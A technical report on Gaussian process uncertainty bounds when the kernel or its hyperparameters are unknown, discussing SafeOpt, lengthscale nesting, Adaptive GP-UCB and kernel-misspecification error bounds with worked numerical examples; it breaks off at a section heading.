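# Gaussian process uncertainty bounds that hold when the kernel or its hyperparameters are unknown

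## What a Gaussian process safety bound assumes, and how exploration stops

Gaussian process regression predicts an unknown function from a few noisy measurements. For each input, it gives a prediction and a standard deviation, which measures how far off the prediction may be. Engineers use it when measurements are expensive and sometimes dangerous, such as when tuning a drone's flight controller, where a bad setting can crash the drone. A safe exploration algorithm starts from a setting that works and tries a new one only if its predicted value, minus a few standard deviations, is still above a safety threshold.

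That rule is reliable only if the standard deviations are. They depend on the kernel, a function that the user chooses before the first measurement and that encodes how quickly the unknown function can change. The usual safety theorems assume that the kernel and the numbers inside it, its hyperparameters, are correct, but in most applications nobody can be sure of either. Researchers have tried several ways around this: assuming that the function changes faster than seems necessary, bounding the distance between the assumed kernel and the true one, putting a probability distribution on the unknown hyperparameters, allowing for unknown correlations between related tasks, keeping a list of candidate kernels, estimating from data a constant that the theorems need, or testing safety without any kernel. Most of these widen the band of uncertainty, and a band wide enough to be valid for every candidate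 can be too wide for the rule to approve any new setting, in which case exploration stops.

### Predictions, kernels and lengthscales

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions. A mean function, which most users set to zero, and a kernel k(x, x′) fix it completely. The kernel gives the covariance between the function's values at two inputs, that is, how strongly knowledge of one value constrains the other. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel

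k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²)),

where s² is the signal variance and ℓ the lengthscale, the distance over which function values stay correlated. With s² = 1 the correlation is 0.61 at a distance of one lengthscale and 0.14 at two. A shorter lengthscale allows functions that vary faster. The lengthscale, the signal variance and the variance of the measurement noise are the model's hyperparameters.

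Suppose that someone has measured the function at inputs x₁, …, xₙ and collected the noisy values in a vector y. Write K for the matrix with entries k(xᵢ, xⱼ), κ(x) for the vector with entries k(xᵢ, x), I for the identity matrix and λ for the noise variance. Conditioning the GP on the data gives a posterior mean μ and a posterior standard deviation σ at every input:

μ(x) = κ(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − κ(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ κ(x)

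The measured values y appear in the first formula but not the second, so once the hyperparameters are fixed, σ depends only on where the measurements lie. Surprising data therefore cannot widen the band, even if the true function varies more quickly than the lengthscale allows.

### The norm that measures complexity

Most safety theorems also require the user to supply a norm bound B, which is an upper limit on the norm ‖f‖ₖ of the function f in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). This space contains weighted sums of copies of the kernel centred at different inputs, f = Σ αᵢ k(·, xᵢ), and the limits of such sums. The squared norm of a weighted sum is Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ). The RKHS norm measures how complex f is relative to the kernel, and for common kernels it penalises rapid oscillation.

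The same function has different norms under different kernels, and overestimating the lengthscale can be worse than underestimating it. A bell-shaped bump of width 0.5 has norm 1 under a unit-variance squared-exponential kernel with lengthscale 0.5, and about 1.36 under lengthscale 0.2 (own calculation, from the Fourier form of the norm). But if the bump has width 0.2 and the assumed lengthscale is 0.5, the integral for the norm diverges, so the bump lies outside the kernel's function space and no finite B is correct for it. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) warn in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that choosing the right family of kernels is not enough, because a wrong hyperparameter within the family can exclude the true function. They also know of no way to turn realistic engineering knowledge into a numerical B outside trivial cases.

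### Two guarantees behind one formula

The bounds in this field nearly all have the same form:

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β σ(x).

The multiplier β sets the half-width of the band. When the inequality holds at all inputs at once with a stated probability, it is called a uniform error bound. Its coverage is the probability that the band contains the true function. This probability can be interpreted in two ways.

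In the frequentist reading f is a fixed function with ‖f‖ₖ ≤ B. Nothing about f is random, and the probability is over the measurement noise alone. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, proved a theorem of this kind with a multiplier that a user can compute from the data at hand. In the form that Fiedler and colleagues later gave, and for a noise variance λ of at most 1, it is

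β = B + (R/√λ) · √( ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) ).

Here R limits the tails of the noise (for Gaussian noise it is the standard deviation) and δ is the permitted probability of failure. With this β, the band contains f at every input and after every measurement with probability at least 1 − δ. The first term accounts for the complexity of the function and the second for noise. The determinant in the second term grows as measurements accumulate, so a valid β also grows. A widely used earlier theorem (Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) replaces the determinant with a worst case over all possible data sets, which makes its band wider.

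The Bayesian reading does not require B, because it treats f as a random draw from the GP. Given the data, f(x) is normally distributed with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x), so it lies within 2σ(x) of the mean with a probability of about 95%. This probability applies to a single input. To cover 21 grid points at once, dividing a 5% failure probability equally among them gives a β of about 3.04. The probability is also an average over the functions that the GP could have produced, so the band may fail nearly always for a particular function, as long as such functions are rare under the prior.

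An experiment by Fiedler and colleagues shows how much the two readings can differ. They generated 100 functions with RKHS norm 10, drew 10,000 noisy data sets of 100 measurements for each, and fitted a GP with the correct kernel and lengthscale. With β = 2, the band missed part of the function in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets on average. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, larger than the mean, so some functions must have left the band in most data sets and others hardly ever. By their description, the measurements covered only the interval from 0 to 1 in a domain from −2 to 2, so extrapolation may account for many of the misses. But safe exploration consists of extrapolation, so those misses still matter.

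Both readings assume that the kernel is correct. The kernel defines the norm that B limits in the frequentist theorem and the distribution from which f is drawn in the Bayesian one. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe point out that their main theorem requires a given, correct kernel, so it does not directly apply when a user infers the hyperparameters from data, by maximum likelihood or otherwise.

### The SafeOpt loop

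Sui and colleagues introduced SafeOpt, the algorithm that most of this literature builds on, in 2015. Their version tests safety with the help of a Lipschitz constant, a limit on the function's slope. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, removed that constant and let the GP decide alone. Their loop runs over a finite grid of inputs:

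1. Measure the function at the seed, an input that is safe from the start.
2. Compute μ and σ at every grid point, and from them a lower bound μ − βσ and an upper bound μ + βσ.
3. Put into the safe set every grid point whose lower bound is at or above the safety threshold.
4. Within the safe set, find the possible maximisers, whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound, and the possible expanders. An input is an expander if a hypothetical noiseless measurement there, equal to its upper bound, would bring at least one new point into the safe set.
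5. Among these candidates, measure the one with the widest band, add the result to the data and return to step 2.

Steps 2, 3 and 4 use the kernel, and a theoretically valid β also depends on it through B and the determinant. Only the measurement is independent of the kernel. An error in the kernel therefore affects both which inputs count as safe and where the algorithm searches for more of them.

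Berkenkamp and colleagues tried the loop on a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, using it to choose among 10,000 combinations of two gains in the drone's position controller. In 30 flights the algorithm found a smooth and fast controller, and performance never fell below the safety threshold. Ordinary Bayesian optimization, which looks for the best input without a safety test, would have started at the corner of the grid where the model was least certain, and the controller there is unstable. Berkenkamp and colleagues set the threshold somewhat below the initial controller's performance because, they explain, the algorithm could not have classified any neighbouring setting as safe if the two had been equal.

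### Hyperparameters set by hand

For the drone, Berkenkamp and colleagues chose β = 2, a lengthscale of 0.05 for both gains, a prior standard deviation of 5% of the initial controller's performance and a noise standard deviation of 10% of that performance. None of these values came from a theorem. They argued that a user who cannot find the right hyperparameters can usually find conservative ones, meaning large variances and short lengthscales, but that using them requires more experiments.

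*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field, including 110 papers with hardware experiments. It finds that most practical applications of safe optimization use a constant β, such as 2 or 3. Short lengthscales are common, and many authors fix the hyperparameters before the first experiment. One group traced safety violations to wrong hyperparameters. The review adds that it is not always clear how to determine these values for a truly unknown function.

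When safety is not a concern, the same reviewers recommend re-estimating the hyperparameters as data arrive, and they cite evidence that favouring longer lengthscales helps in high dimensions. This advice does not carry over to safe exploration, because the early estimates are based on a handful of points near the seed, and overestimating the lengthscale immediately enlarges the safe set. In *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a study of antenna tuning, raising the lengthscale from 1 to 4 led to more exploration and a higher risk of selecting unsafe points.

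Using a constant β can make exploration unsafe. When Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one test function with β = 2, it tried an unsafe input in 2,862 runs. With the theoretical β, there were no violations when the norm was correct, but 1,338 when it was set too low, at 2.5. All three tests used the right kernel, which practitioners can't count on having.

### An example with one seed

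A small example shows how the lengthscale affects the safe set. Its numbers were calculated for this report from the formulas above. An input x is safe if f(x) ≥ 0. The seed is x = 0, with one measurement y = 1. The noise standard deviation is 0.1, so λ = 0.01. The kernel is squared-exponential with unit variance, the grid step is 0.1, and β = 2. The correlation between f(x) and f(0) is ρ = exp(−x²/(2ℓ²)), so the posterior mean is μ(x) = ρ/1.01 and the posterior variance is σ²(x) = 1 − ρ²/1.01.

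| x | μ, ℓ = 0.5 | σ, ℓ = 0.5 | μ − 2σ, ℓ = 0.5 | μ, ℓ = 0.2 | σ, ℓ = 0.2 | μ − 2σ, ℓ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.48 | −0.08 |
| 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.99 |
| 0.3 | 0.83 | 0.56 | −0.29 | 0.32 | 0.95 | −1.57 |

The lower bound crosses zero where ρ falls to 0.90, about 0.46 lengthscales from the seed. For ℓ = 0.5, this certified radius is 0.23, and the safe set gains two grid points on each side. For ℓ = 0.2, it is 0.092, and the safe set gains none.

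In the first case, exploration continues. If the algorithm measures at x = 0.2 and again finds 1, the points 0.3 and 0.4 join the safe set. In the second case, the algorithm may measure only the seed, and exploration stops permanently because measuring it again cannot add any points to the safe set. Even if f(0) = 1 were known exactly, the prediction at x = 0.1 would be 0.88 with a standard deviation of 0.47, so the lower bound, 0.88 − 2 × 0.47, would still be below zero. Exact knowledge of f(0) would increase the radius only from 0.46 to 0.47 lengthscales, or 0.094, which falls short of the next grid point at 0.1.

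Whether the refusal at x = 0.1 is reasonable depends on which lengthscale is true. If f came from a GP with ℓ = 0.2, the chance that f is negative would be about 3% at x = 0.1 and about 23% at x = 0.2, which the model with ℓ = 0.5 certifies as safe. In that case, the wide band guards against a real risk. If ℓ = 0.5 is true, the band at x = 0.1 is over-conservative, meaning that it is wider than coverage requires and keeps safe inputs out of the safe set.

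Whether exploration stops also depends on the grid step. With a step of 0.05, the model with ℓ = 0.2 would certify a neighbouring point as safe, and exploration could continue from there in smaller steps. Berkenkamp and colleagues used a grid step of about a seventh of their lengthscale, whereas the step here is half a lengthscale. But a finer grid requires more measurements, and each one may be a flight or a treatment session.

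A larger multiplier β, like a shorter lengthscale, shrinks the certified region and can stop exploration. With ℓ = 0.5 and one measurement, the certified radius is 0.15 for β = 3, 0.11 for β = 4 and 0.085 for β = 5. The first two radii reach one grid point on each side of the seed, but the third reaches none, so exploration stops. Above β ≈ 9.95 even the seed is not certified as safe, because the lower bound at x = 0, which is 0.99 − β × 0.0995, becomes negative. Some versions of SafeOpt keep the seed in the safe set by definition, so the algorithm can continue to measure there.

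The frequentist theorem requires these larger values. In the example, with δ = 0.01 and R = 0.1, the formula for β gives B + 3.72 after one measurement. B is at least 1, because f(0) = 1 and a function's value cannot exceed its norm when the kernel has unit variance. So β is at least 4.72, and the radius for ℓ = 0.5 is at most 0.092, short of the first grid point at 0.1. More measurements at the seed reduce σ there but raise β, and as long as they average 1, the radius never reaches 0.1. The algorithm can move in this example only because β was set by hand to 2. Fiedler and colleagues also observe that the standard theoretical bounds can prevent exploration entirely, and that setting B too cautiously can leave the algorithm stuck.

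### A stop looks like success

SafeOpt's output does not show whether the search finished or stopped prematurely. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), by Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, gives the usual convergence argument that once the safe set has stopped growing for long enough, the algorithm has explored the safely reachable set to the desired accuracy, and its best input is close to the best one in that set. The theorem compares the algorithm only with what a cautious explorer could reach from the seed under the same assumptions.

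*Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024) defines the largest reachable safe set explicitly in terms of the GP posterior, as the region that every GP with a valid band could reach from the seed. The algorithm's safe set can only grow or stay the same, every point in it is safe with probability at least 1 − δ, and the algorithm eventually finds the best reachable input. These guarantees can hold even when the reachable set contains only the seed. In the example with ℓ = 0.2, an algorithm that stays at x = 0 forever has found the best input it can reach. A convergence guarantee therefore does not protect against over-conservatism, because a more pessimistic kernel shrinks the reachable set along with the algorithm's safe set.

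### Bounds for a whole set of kernels

If the right kernel is uncertain, one remedy is to require safety under every plausible one. A robust bound stays valid for every kernel or hyperparameter value in a stated set. The simplest construction computes a band for each member of the set, then takes the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound at each input. If the true kernel is in the set, the combined band contains that kernel's band, so it has at least the same coverage, even if no one knows which kernel is the true one.

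An input enters the safe set only if it is certified safe under every candidate, so the candidate with the lowest lower bound determines the result, however implausible that candidate is. Suppose the user in the example is unsure whether the lengthscale is 0.5 or 0.2 and asks for a bound that is valid for both. At x = 0.1 the two lower bounds are 0.53 and −0.08, so the robust lower bound is −0.08. The safe set never grows beyond the seed, even if the true lengthscale is 0.5.

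## Assuming a shorter lengthscale than the true one: Adaptive GP-UCB

For the common kernels, any function with a finite norm under one lengthscale also has a finite norm under every shorter one, a property that need not hold across an arbitrary list of kernels. A user who is unsure of the lengthscale can therefore assume a short one and compute a single band, instead of one for each candidate. The norm bound B then has to increase, a step that one published theorem omits. Adaptive GP-UCB, an optimization algorithm from 2019, keeps shortening the lengthscale as measurements accumulate, so the user doesn't need to know in advance how short it should be. The algorithm eventually finds the optimum, but it doesn't guarantee that its early measurements are safe.

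### Shorter lengthscales keep the function but raise its norm

The nesting result comes from Bull (2011), in *Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms*. It concerns kernels that depend only on the difference x − x′. For such a kernel, the squared norm of a function is an integral over frequencies ω:

‖f‖²_θ = ∫ |f̂(ω)|² / k̂_θ(ω) dω.

Here θ = (θ₁, …, θ_d) lists the lengthscales, one for each input dimension. The Fourier transforms f̂ and k̂_θ measure how much of each frequency the function and the kernel contain. A function has a large norm if it contains a lot of a frequency that the kernel contains little of.

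The proof compares the lengthscales θ with shorter ones θ′, where θ′ᵢ ≤ θᵢ in every dimension:

1. Longer lengthscales stretch the kernel, which squeezes its transform towards zero frequency and makes it taller: k̂_θ(ω) = θ₁⋯θ_d · k̂(θ₁ω₁, …, θ_dω_d). The k̂ on the right belongs to the kernel with all lengthscales equal to 1.
2. Bull assumes that k̂ depends only on the distance from zero frequency and never increases with that distance. The point (θ′₁ω₁, …, θ′_dω_d) is at least as close to zero as (θ₁ω₁, …, θ_dω_d), so k̂ is at least as large there.
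3. It follows that k̂_θ′(ω) ≥ k̂_θ(ω) · ∏ᵢ θ′ᵢ/θᵢ at every frequency.
4. Substituting this into the integral gives

‖f‖²_θ′ ≤ ‖f‖²_θ · ∏ᵢ θᵢ/θ′ᵢ.

The right-hand side is finite whenever f has a finite norm under θ, so f stays in the function space. If the domain is part of the full space, the same argument applies to the smallest-norm extension of f.

Shortening the lengthscale from 0.5 to 0.2 in one dimension multiplies the squared norm by at most 2.5, and the norm by at most 1.58. The norm of the bump of width 0.5 in the previous section rose from 1 to 1.36. For a bump of width 2, the norm rises by a factor of 1.57 (own calculation). Slowly varying functions are affected most because a unit-variance kernel has a fixed total variance, and a shorter lengthscale spreads it over a wider range of frequencies, leaving less for the low ones. In several dimensions the ratios multiply, so the same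 change in four dimensions can raise the norm by a factor of up to 6.25.

The squared-exponential kernel and the Matérn kernels, a popular family whose functions are less smooth, satisfy Bull's assumption. The lemma does not cover a kernel built for oscillations near one fixed frequency, because its transform peaks away from zero, which violates the assumption.

Bull also proves that, for Matérn kernels, multiplying all lengthscales by t > 1 keeps the function in the space and multiplies its squared norm by at most a constant times t^(2ν), where ν is the kernel's smoothness parameter. Overestimating a Matérn kernel's lengthscale therefore makes a given B too small, but some larger B is still correct. With the squared-exponential kernel, there may be no correct B.

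### A theorem that leaves B unchanged

Fiedler and colleagues claim in their 2021 paper that B does not have to increase. According to their Proposition 4, their error bound for the squared-exponential kernel "holds true without change", with the same B, when the lengthscale is underestimated. They derive this from a more general proposition, which requires that the true kernel's function space lie inside the assumed kernel's and that no function in the true kernel's space have a larger norm in the assumed kernel's space.

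The first condition holds by the nesting lemma, but the bump whose norm grows from 1 to 1.36 violates the second. The second condition fails for every pair of different lengthscales. By a standard theorem on these spaces, it holds exactly when the assumed kernel minus the true kernel is positive semidefinite, meaning that no matrix of its values at finitely many inputs has a negative eigenvalue. Both kernels equal 1 when their two inputs coincide, so for two distinct inputs the 2 × 2 matrix of differences has zeros on the diagonal and some number a ≠ 0 off the diagonal. Its eigenvalues are a and −a, one of which is negative.

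The premise fails, and a counterexample shows that the conclusion can fail too (own calculation). Let the true lengthscale be 0.5 and the assumed one 0.2, in 20 input dimensions. The GP uses λ = 0.01 and 20 noiseless measurements, one on each axis at distance 0.235 from the origin. Then R = 0 and β = B. At the origin σ is 0.36, so with B = 1 the band should extend 0.36 to either side of the prediction. Yet some function with norm 1 under the true kernel differs from the prediction there by 0.58, which puts it outside the band.

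Replacing B with B · √(∏ᵢ θᵢ/θ′ᵢ) fixes this, and the lemma justifies it for any true θ above the assumed θ′. The factor can be much larger than necessary, as in the 20-dimensional example, where it is about 9,500 but 1.6 would have been enough for those 20 measurements.

Fiedler and colleagues tested their proposition in one dimension, where the error is harder to notice. They generated 50 functions of norm 2 with lengthscale 0.5, drew 10,000 data sets of 50 measurements for each, and fitted a GP with lengthscale 0.2. The band contained the function every time. With δ = 0.1 the multiplier averaged 4.20, more than half of it from the noise term. The corrected norm bound, 2 × 1.58 = 3.16, would raise the multiplier to about 5.36. But the band had also never failed in their runs with the correct kernel, so it was wide enough for a norm bound that was too small to go unnoticed.

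The experiment does support the general advice to err toward a shorter lengthscale. With the two lengthscales swapped, so that the GP assumed 0.5 and the true value was 0.2, 13 of the 50 functions left the band more often than a δ of 0.0001 permits.

### With a known lower limit on the lengthscales

The corrected lemma gives a band that is safe to use from the first measurement, even when the true lengthscales are unknown. If they lie between θ^L and θ^U, and B bounds the function's norm under them, then a GP with lengthscales θ^L and norm bound B · √(∏ᵢ θᵢ^U/θᵢ^L) has a valid band.

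In the example with one seed, where B = 1 and the lengthscale was 0.5, the theoretical β was 4.72 and the certified radius was 0.092. Assuming a lengthscale of 0.2 with the same β reduces the radius to 0.037. The correction to B raises β to 5.30, which reduces the radius to 0.031. In one dimension, most of the reduction comes from the shorter lengthscale itself. A user who wants to keep exploring would need a grid step of about 0.03, a third of what the correct lengthscale would allow.

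*Theoretical Analysis of Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Gaussian Process Hyper-Parameters* (Wang and de Freitas, 2014) also uses a known lower limit, but for optimization without a safety test. The danger there is that the algorithm becomes overconfident and settles on a local optimum. Bull had shown that a common optimization rule can fail permanently when the kernel has finite smoothness and its scale and lengthscales are estimated from the data in the standard way. For any norm bound, there is a function within it on which the rule, with probability as close to 1 as one likes, never comes within some fixed distance of the best value.

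Wang and de Freitas let the user estimate the lengthscales by any method, as long as the estimates stay between a lower limit θ^L and an upper limit θ^U, which the algorithm can reduce. The algorithm counts how many points in a row it selects where the posterior variance is already below the noise variance, which suggests that measuring there adds little information. After five such points, it lowers the largest upper limits, for instance by half, but never below θ^L. If the function belongs to the kernel's function space for some lengthscales above θ^L, the upper limit reaches a suitable value after finitely many reductions.

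They measure success by regret, the gap between the best possible value and the value at the chosen input, summed over all measurements. Not knowing the lengthscales loosens their regret bound in two ways. The bound includes the product of the ratios θᵢ^U/θᵢ^L from the nesting lemma, and it uses the maximum information gain for the shortest lengthscales θ^L. The maximum information gain is the most that a given number of measurements could reveal about the function. Choosing a small θ^L to be safe therefore weakens the guarantee, even if the function turns out to be smooth.

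The demonstration uses a function on the interval from 0 to 1 with a broad hill of height 2 and a narrow peak of height 4, whose lengthscale is a tenth of the hill's. Standard Bayesian optimization, which averaged over lengthscales inferred from the data, had not found the peak after 60 measurements and would have found it only by chance. The version with the falling limit found it. This is a single constructed function, and the inferred lengthscales are wrong for it because most of the early data come from the hill.

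### Adaptive GP-UCB

A lower limit is still something the user has to know. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2019), in *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters*, do without one. Their algorithm, Adaptive GP-UCB, modifies GP-UCB, a standard method that always measures where the upper bound μ + βσ is highest. The user supplies initial guesses θ₀ and B₀ and two increasing functions of the number of measurements t, g(t) and b(t), both equal to 1 at the start. The algorithm then uses

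θ_t = θ₀ / g(t)  and  B_t = b(t) · g(t)^d · B₀.

The function g shortens the lengthscales. The factor g(t)^d compensates for the resulting growth in norm, and b(t) covers the case where B₀ was already too small. Since the lemma multiplies the squared norm by g^d, a factor of g^(d/2) would be enough, so the schedule is valid but more cautious than necessary. For example, halving the lengthscales in four dimensions multiplies B by 16, when 4 would be enough.

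At each step the algorithm computes the GP with θ_t and the multiplier

β_t = B_t + 4R · √( I_t + 1 + ln(1/δ) ),

where I_t, half the logarithm of det(I + K/λ), is the information that the measurements have supplied under the current lengthscales. It measures at the highest upper bound, adds the result to the data and repeats.

If both schedules grow without limit, there comes a step t₀ after which the lengthscales are short enough and the norm bound large enough for the true function. By the nesting lemma, shortening the lengthscales further never excludes the function again. The main theorem splits the run at this step. With probability at least 1 − δ,

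regret after t steps ≤ 2B · t₀ + √( C · t · β_t² · I_t ),

t₀ = max( g⁻¹(maxᵢ θ₀,ᵢ/θᵢ), b⁻¹(B/B₀) ),

where θ and B are the true lengthscales and norm bound and C depends only on the noise. Before t₀ the band may be wrong, and the theorem simply charges the largest possible loss, 2B, for each measurement. After t₀ the band is valid and the usual analysis of GP-UCB applies. An algorithm is called no-regret if its average regret per measurement tends to zero, and Adaptive GP-UCB has this property as long as the second term grows more slowly than t.

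### How fast the lengthscales may shrink

That condition limits g, because the second term also grows as the lengthscales shrink. With shorter lengthscales, measurements are less correlated, so each one can provide more information and the algorithm has more left to learn. Berkenkamp and colleagues calculate that for the squared-exponential kernel the maximum information gain is at most of order g(t)^d · (ln t)^(d+1). Halving all the lengthscales multiplies this bound by 2^d.

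Their rates imply that g must stay below roughly t^(1/(3d)), ignoring logarithms and the growth of b (own calculation). At that limit, ignoring constants, the lengthscales halve after 8 measurements in one dimension but only after 4,096 in four. With the smaller factor g^(d/2) in the norm bound, the limit would be t^(1/(2d)), and halving them in four dimensions would take 256 measurements. The unnecessarily large norm bound B therefore slows the search for the right lengthscale in practice.

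The simplest schedule in the paper, g(t) = b(t) = ln t, satisfies the theorem's conditions in any dimension but grows slowly. If the true lengthscale is a fifth of the initial guess, g reaches the required value after about 148 measurements. If it is a tenth, g needs about 22,000, which is too many for most of the expensive experiments that people use Bayesian optimization for.

Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore propose adjusting the speed to the data. The user chooses a reference regret p(t), such as t^0.9, which sets how much regret is acceptable for the sake of exploration. At each step the algorithm estimates an upper bound on its regret so far, assuming that the current model is right. This estimate is high while the algorithm is still learning, then levels off and falls below p(t) once the algorithm settles on an apparent optimum. The algorithm then increases the combined scaling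 of lengthscales and norm bound until the estimate matches p(t) again, and never reduces the scaling afterwards. A fixed weight divides the increase between g and b.

In these terms, Wang and de Freitas's rule corresponds to a reference regret that grows in proportion to t. Under this rule, the algorithm explores at a constant rate until the lengthscales reach their lower limit, and it would explore forever if there were no limit.

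The algorithm can also combine this schedule with ordinary estimation, either by dividing the estimated lengthscales by g(t) or by using θ₀/g(t) as an upper limit on them. If the estimates are good, the early part of the search is almost as efficient as usual.

### Experiments

In the first test the function had a lengthscale of 0.1 and norm 2, while the algorithm started from a lengthscale of 1. Over ten random starts, with a reference regret of t^0.9, Adaptive GP-UCB found near-optimal inputs almost as quickly as GP-UCB with the true hyperparameters. Its total regret was larger because it kept exploring. A competing method that averaged over lengthscales sampled from their posterior got stuck in a local optimum. Because the function was almost linear apart from one bump, this method overestimated the lengthscale by a factor of about two, even though its prior gave more weight to short lengthscales.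 A variant of Wang and de Freitas's rule without a lower limit found good inputs but kept exploring at a constant rate, so its average regret did not tend to zero.

In the second test, both algorithms started with a norm bound of B₀ = 0.25, although the functions had norm 4. GP-UCB had the correct lengthscale but still failed to converge, because its confidence band was too narrow for it to explore at all. Adaptive GP-UCB came close to the optimum, even though its initial lengthscale was also ten times too long.

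In the third test, the algorithms tuned four settings of a classifier for handwritten digits, such as its learning rate. All of them found good settings quickly. The competitors then kept measuring the same inputs, while Adaptive GP-UCB tried others and found nothing better. Berkenkamp and colleagues regard this as added confidence that the optimum is global, but a user who pays for each measurement would also be paying for a search that didn't improve the result.

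*Bayesian Optimization of CVaR with Unknown Hyperparameters* (Margraf, Hanselle and colleagues, 2026), a paper on optimizing for the worst outcomes instead of the average, describes the schedule as "data-independent and known to be over-exploratory". It builds instead on algorithms that discard candidate lengthscales. The remark is one sentence in a review of related work, and the paper does not test it. "Data-independent" fits the logarithmic schedule but not the reference-regret version, which responds to data. "Over-exploratory" agrees with the experiments above and with the theory, since the lengthscales keep shrinking after they pass the true value.

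### Low regret does not make exploration safe

The regret theorem holds for any finite number of wrong bands before t₀. This is reasonable in optimization, because a poor measurement adds at most 2B to the total regret, and its effect on the average becomes negligible after enough later successes. In a safety task, a poor measurement may crash a drone, and later successes don't compensate for that. The user also can't wait for t₀ to pass, because it depends on the true lengthscales and norm, which are unknown.

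Adaptive GP-UCB also starts with a long lengthscale, when safety requires a short one. In its standard form, the initial lengthscale is the diameter of the domain and B₀ is 1, and under this model the function hardly varies. A safety test based on this model would certify inputs far from the seed at the start, when there are the fewest data to contradict it. In the example with one seed, an algorithm that starts with lengthscale 0.5 may try x = 0.2 before the schedule makes any change, however short the true lengthscale is.

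The schedule would not help exploration later on either. GP-UCB samples where the upper bound is high, so a wider band leads it to sample new inputs. But a safe exploration algorithm needs a high lower bound, which a wider band reduces. If the schedule never stopped shortening the lengthscale, the algorithm would eventually no longer certify inputs that it had already visited safely, unless it kept returning to measure them.

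Reversing the schedule, by starting with short lengthscales and lengthening them as the data seem to permit, would avoid the early violations. But data alone cannot justify the longer lengthscales because, as Bull points out, a function can look simple at every measured input and still have a spike between them. To lengthen safely, the user has to add an assumption about which functions or lengthscales are plausible. Without one, the user can fix a lower limit on the lengthscale in advance and keep to it. The certified radius in the example is then limited to 0.031 because the user does not know whether the lengthscale is 0.5 or 0.2.

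## Bounding the distance between the assumed and the true kernel

A lower limit on the lengthscale protects the user only if the assumed family of kernels is right. A function built from Matérn kernels may have an infinite norm under every squared-exponential kernel, however short the lengthscale. One proposal therefore allows the true kernel to be any member of a given list, and another allows any kernel close enough to the assumed one. The first bounds an average error, which is not enough for a safety test. The second bounds the error uniformly, but its published band is never narrower than one a user could draw without any measurements. A different proof from the same assumption gives a useful band when the true and assumed kernels are nearly equal.

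### The average error for a list of kernels

Beckers, Umlauft and Hirche (2018), in *Mean Square Prediction Error of Misspecified Gaussian Process Models*, let the user list candidate kernels with a range for each hyperparameter. They assume that the function is a random draw from a GP whose kernel k̃ is on the list. The user predicts with a kernel k, which may differ from k̃.

The prediction is a weighted sum of the measurements, μ(x) = Σ hᵢyᵢ, with weights h = (K + λI)⁻¹κ(x) that depend only on the assumed kernel. For a single output, its mean squared error at x is

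M(x) = k̃(x, x) − 2 Σᵢ hᵢ k̃(x, xᵢ) + Σᵢ Σⱼ hᵢhⱼ k̃(xᵢ, xⱼ) + λ Σᵢ hᵢ².

Since k̃ is unknown, Beckers and colleagues replace each term with its worst value over the list. Their general theorem keeps only the terms that increase the error, so the result is never below the largest prior variance on the list, and measurements cannot improve it. Their second theorem is more useful, but it requires kernel values to increase with every hyperparameter, as they do for the squared-exponential and Matérn kernels. It evaluates terms that increase the error at the upper ends of the hyperparameter ranges and terms that reduce it at the lower ends. If the list contains only the true kernel, the bound equals the ordinary posterior variance.

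In the example with one seed, suppose the user assumes a lengthscale of 0.5 but allows the true one to be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.5. At x = 0.1, the square root of the bound is 0.49, while the model's σ is 0.22 (own calculation). The prediction of 0.97 minus twice the square root of the bound is −0.006, so x = 0.1 is narrowly excluded from the safe set.

In this example the wrong kernel affects the error estimate far more than the prediction. *Robust Prediction Variance Estimation for Gaussian Process Regression Under Covariance Smoothness Misspecification* (2026) splits the mean squared error into the variance that the best weights would leave and a non-negative excess due to the wrong weights. If the true lengthscale is 0.2, the mean squared error at x = 0.1 is 0.238, of which the excess is only 0.009, but the model reports a variance of 0.049. *Asymptotic analysis of the role of spatial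 sampling for covariance parameter estimation* (2013) proves that, for many measurements on a regular grid, the excess lies between two constant multiples of the summed squared difference between the kernels. A small error in the kernel therefore reduces accuracy very little, even where it makes the reported uncertainty misleading.

Beckers and colleagues tested their second theorem on a simulated one-dimensional system with a Matérn kernel, a lengthscale of 5.2 and a signal standard deviation of 1.6. They fitted a squared-exponential kernel to 10 measurements by maximum likelihood and obtained a lengthscale of 0.36 and a signal standard deviation of 0.32. The fitted model's variance could therefore never exceed about 0.1, although the true process has a variance of 2.56. The new bound stayed above the true error for all three sets of hyperparameter ranges they tried, which extended 10%,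 100% and 200% around the true values.

However, the two wider sets start at zero, where the terms that reduce the error vanish. The bound is at least 10.2 for the 100% ranges and 23.0 for the 200% ranges (own calculation). Predicting zero everywhere, without any data, would give a mean squared error of only 2.56.

Even a tight bound on M(x) does not guarantee safety, because M(x), like the Bayesian reading in the first section, is an average over random functions and applies to one input at a time. A user could cover a finite grid by multiplying √M(x) by a larger number, such as the 3.04 that covers 21 points, but only if the weights h do not depend on the measured values. SafeOpt breaks this condition because it chooses each input using earlier measurements. Fitting the hyperparameters to the same data, as in the simulation, also breaks it.

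### A multiplier computed from the data

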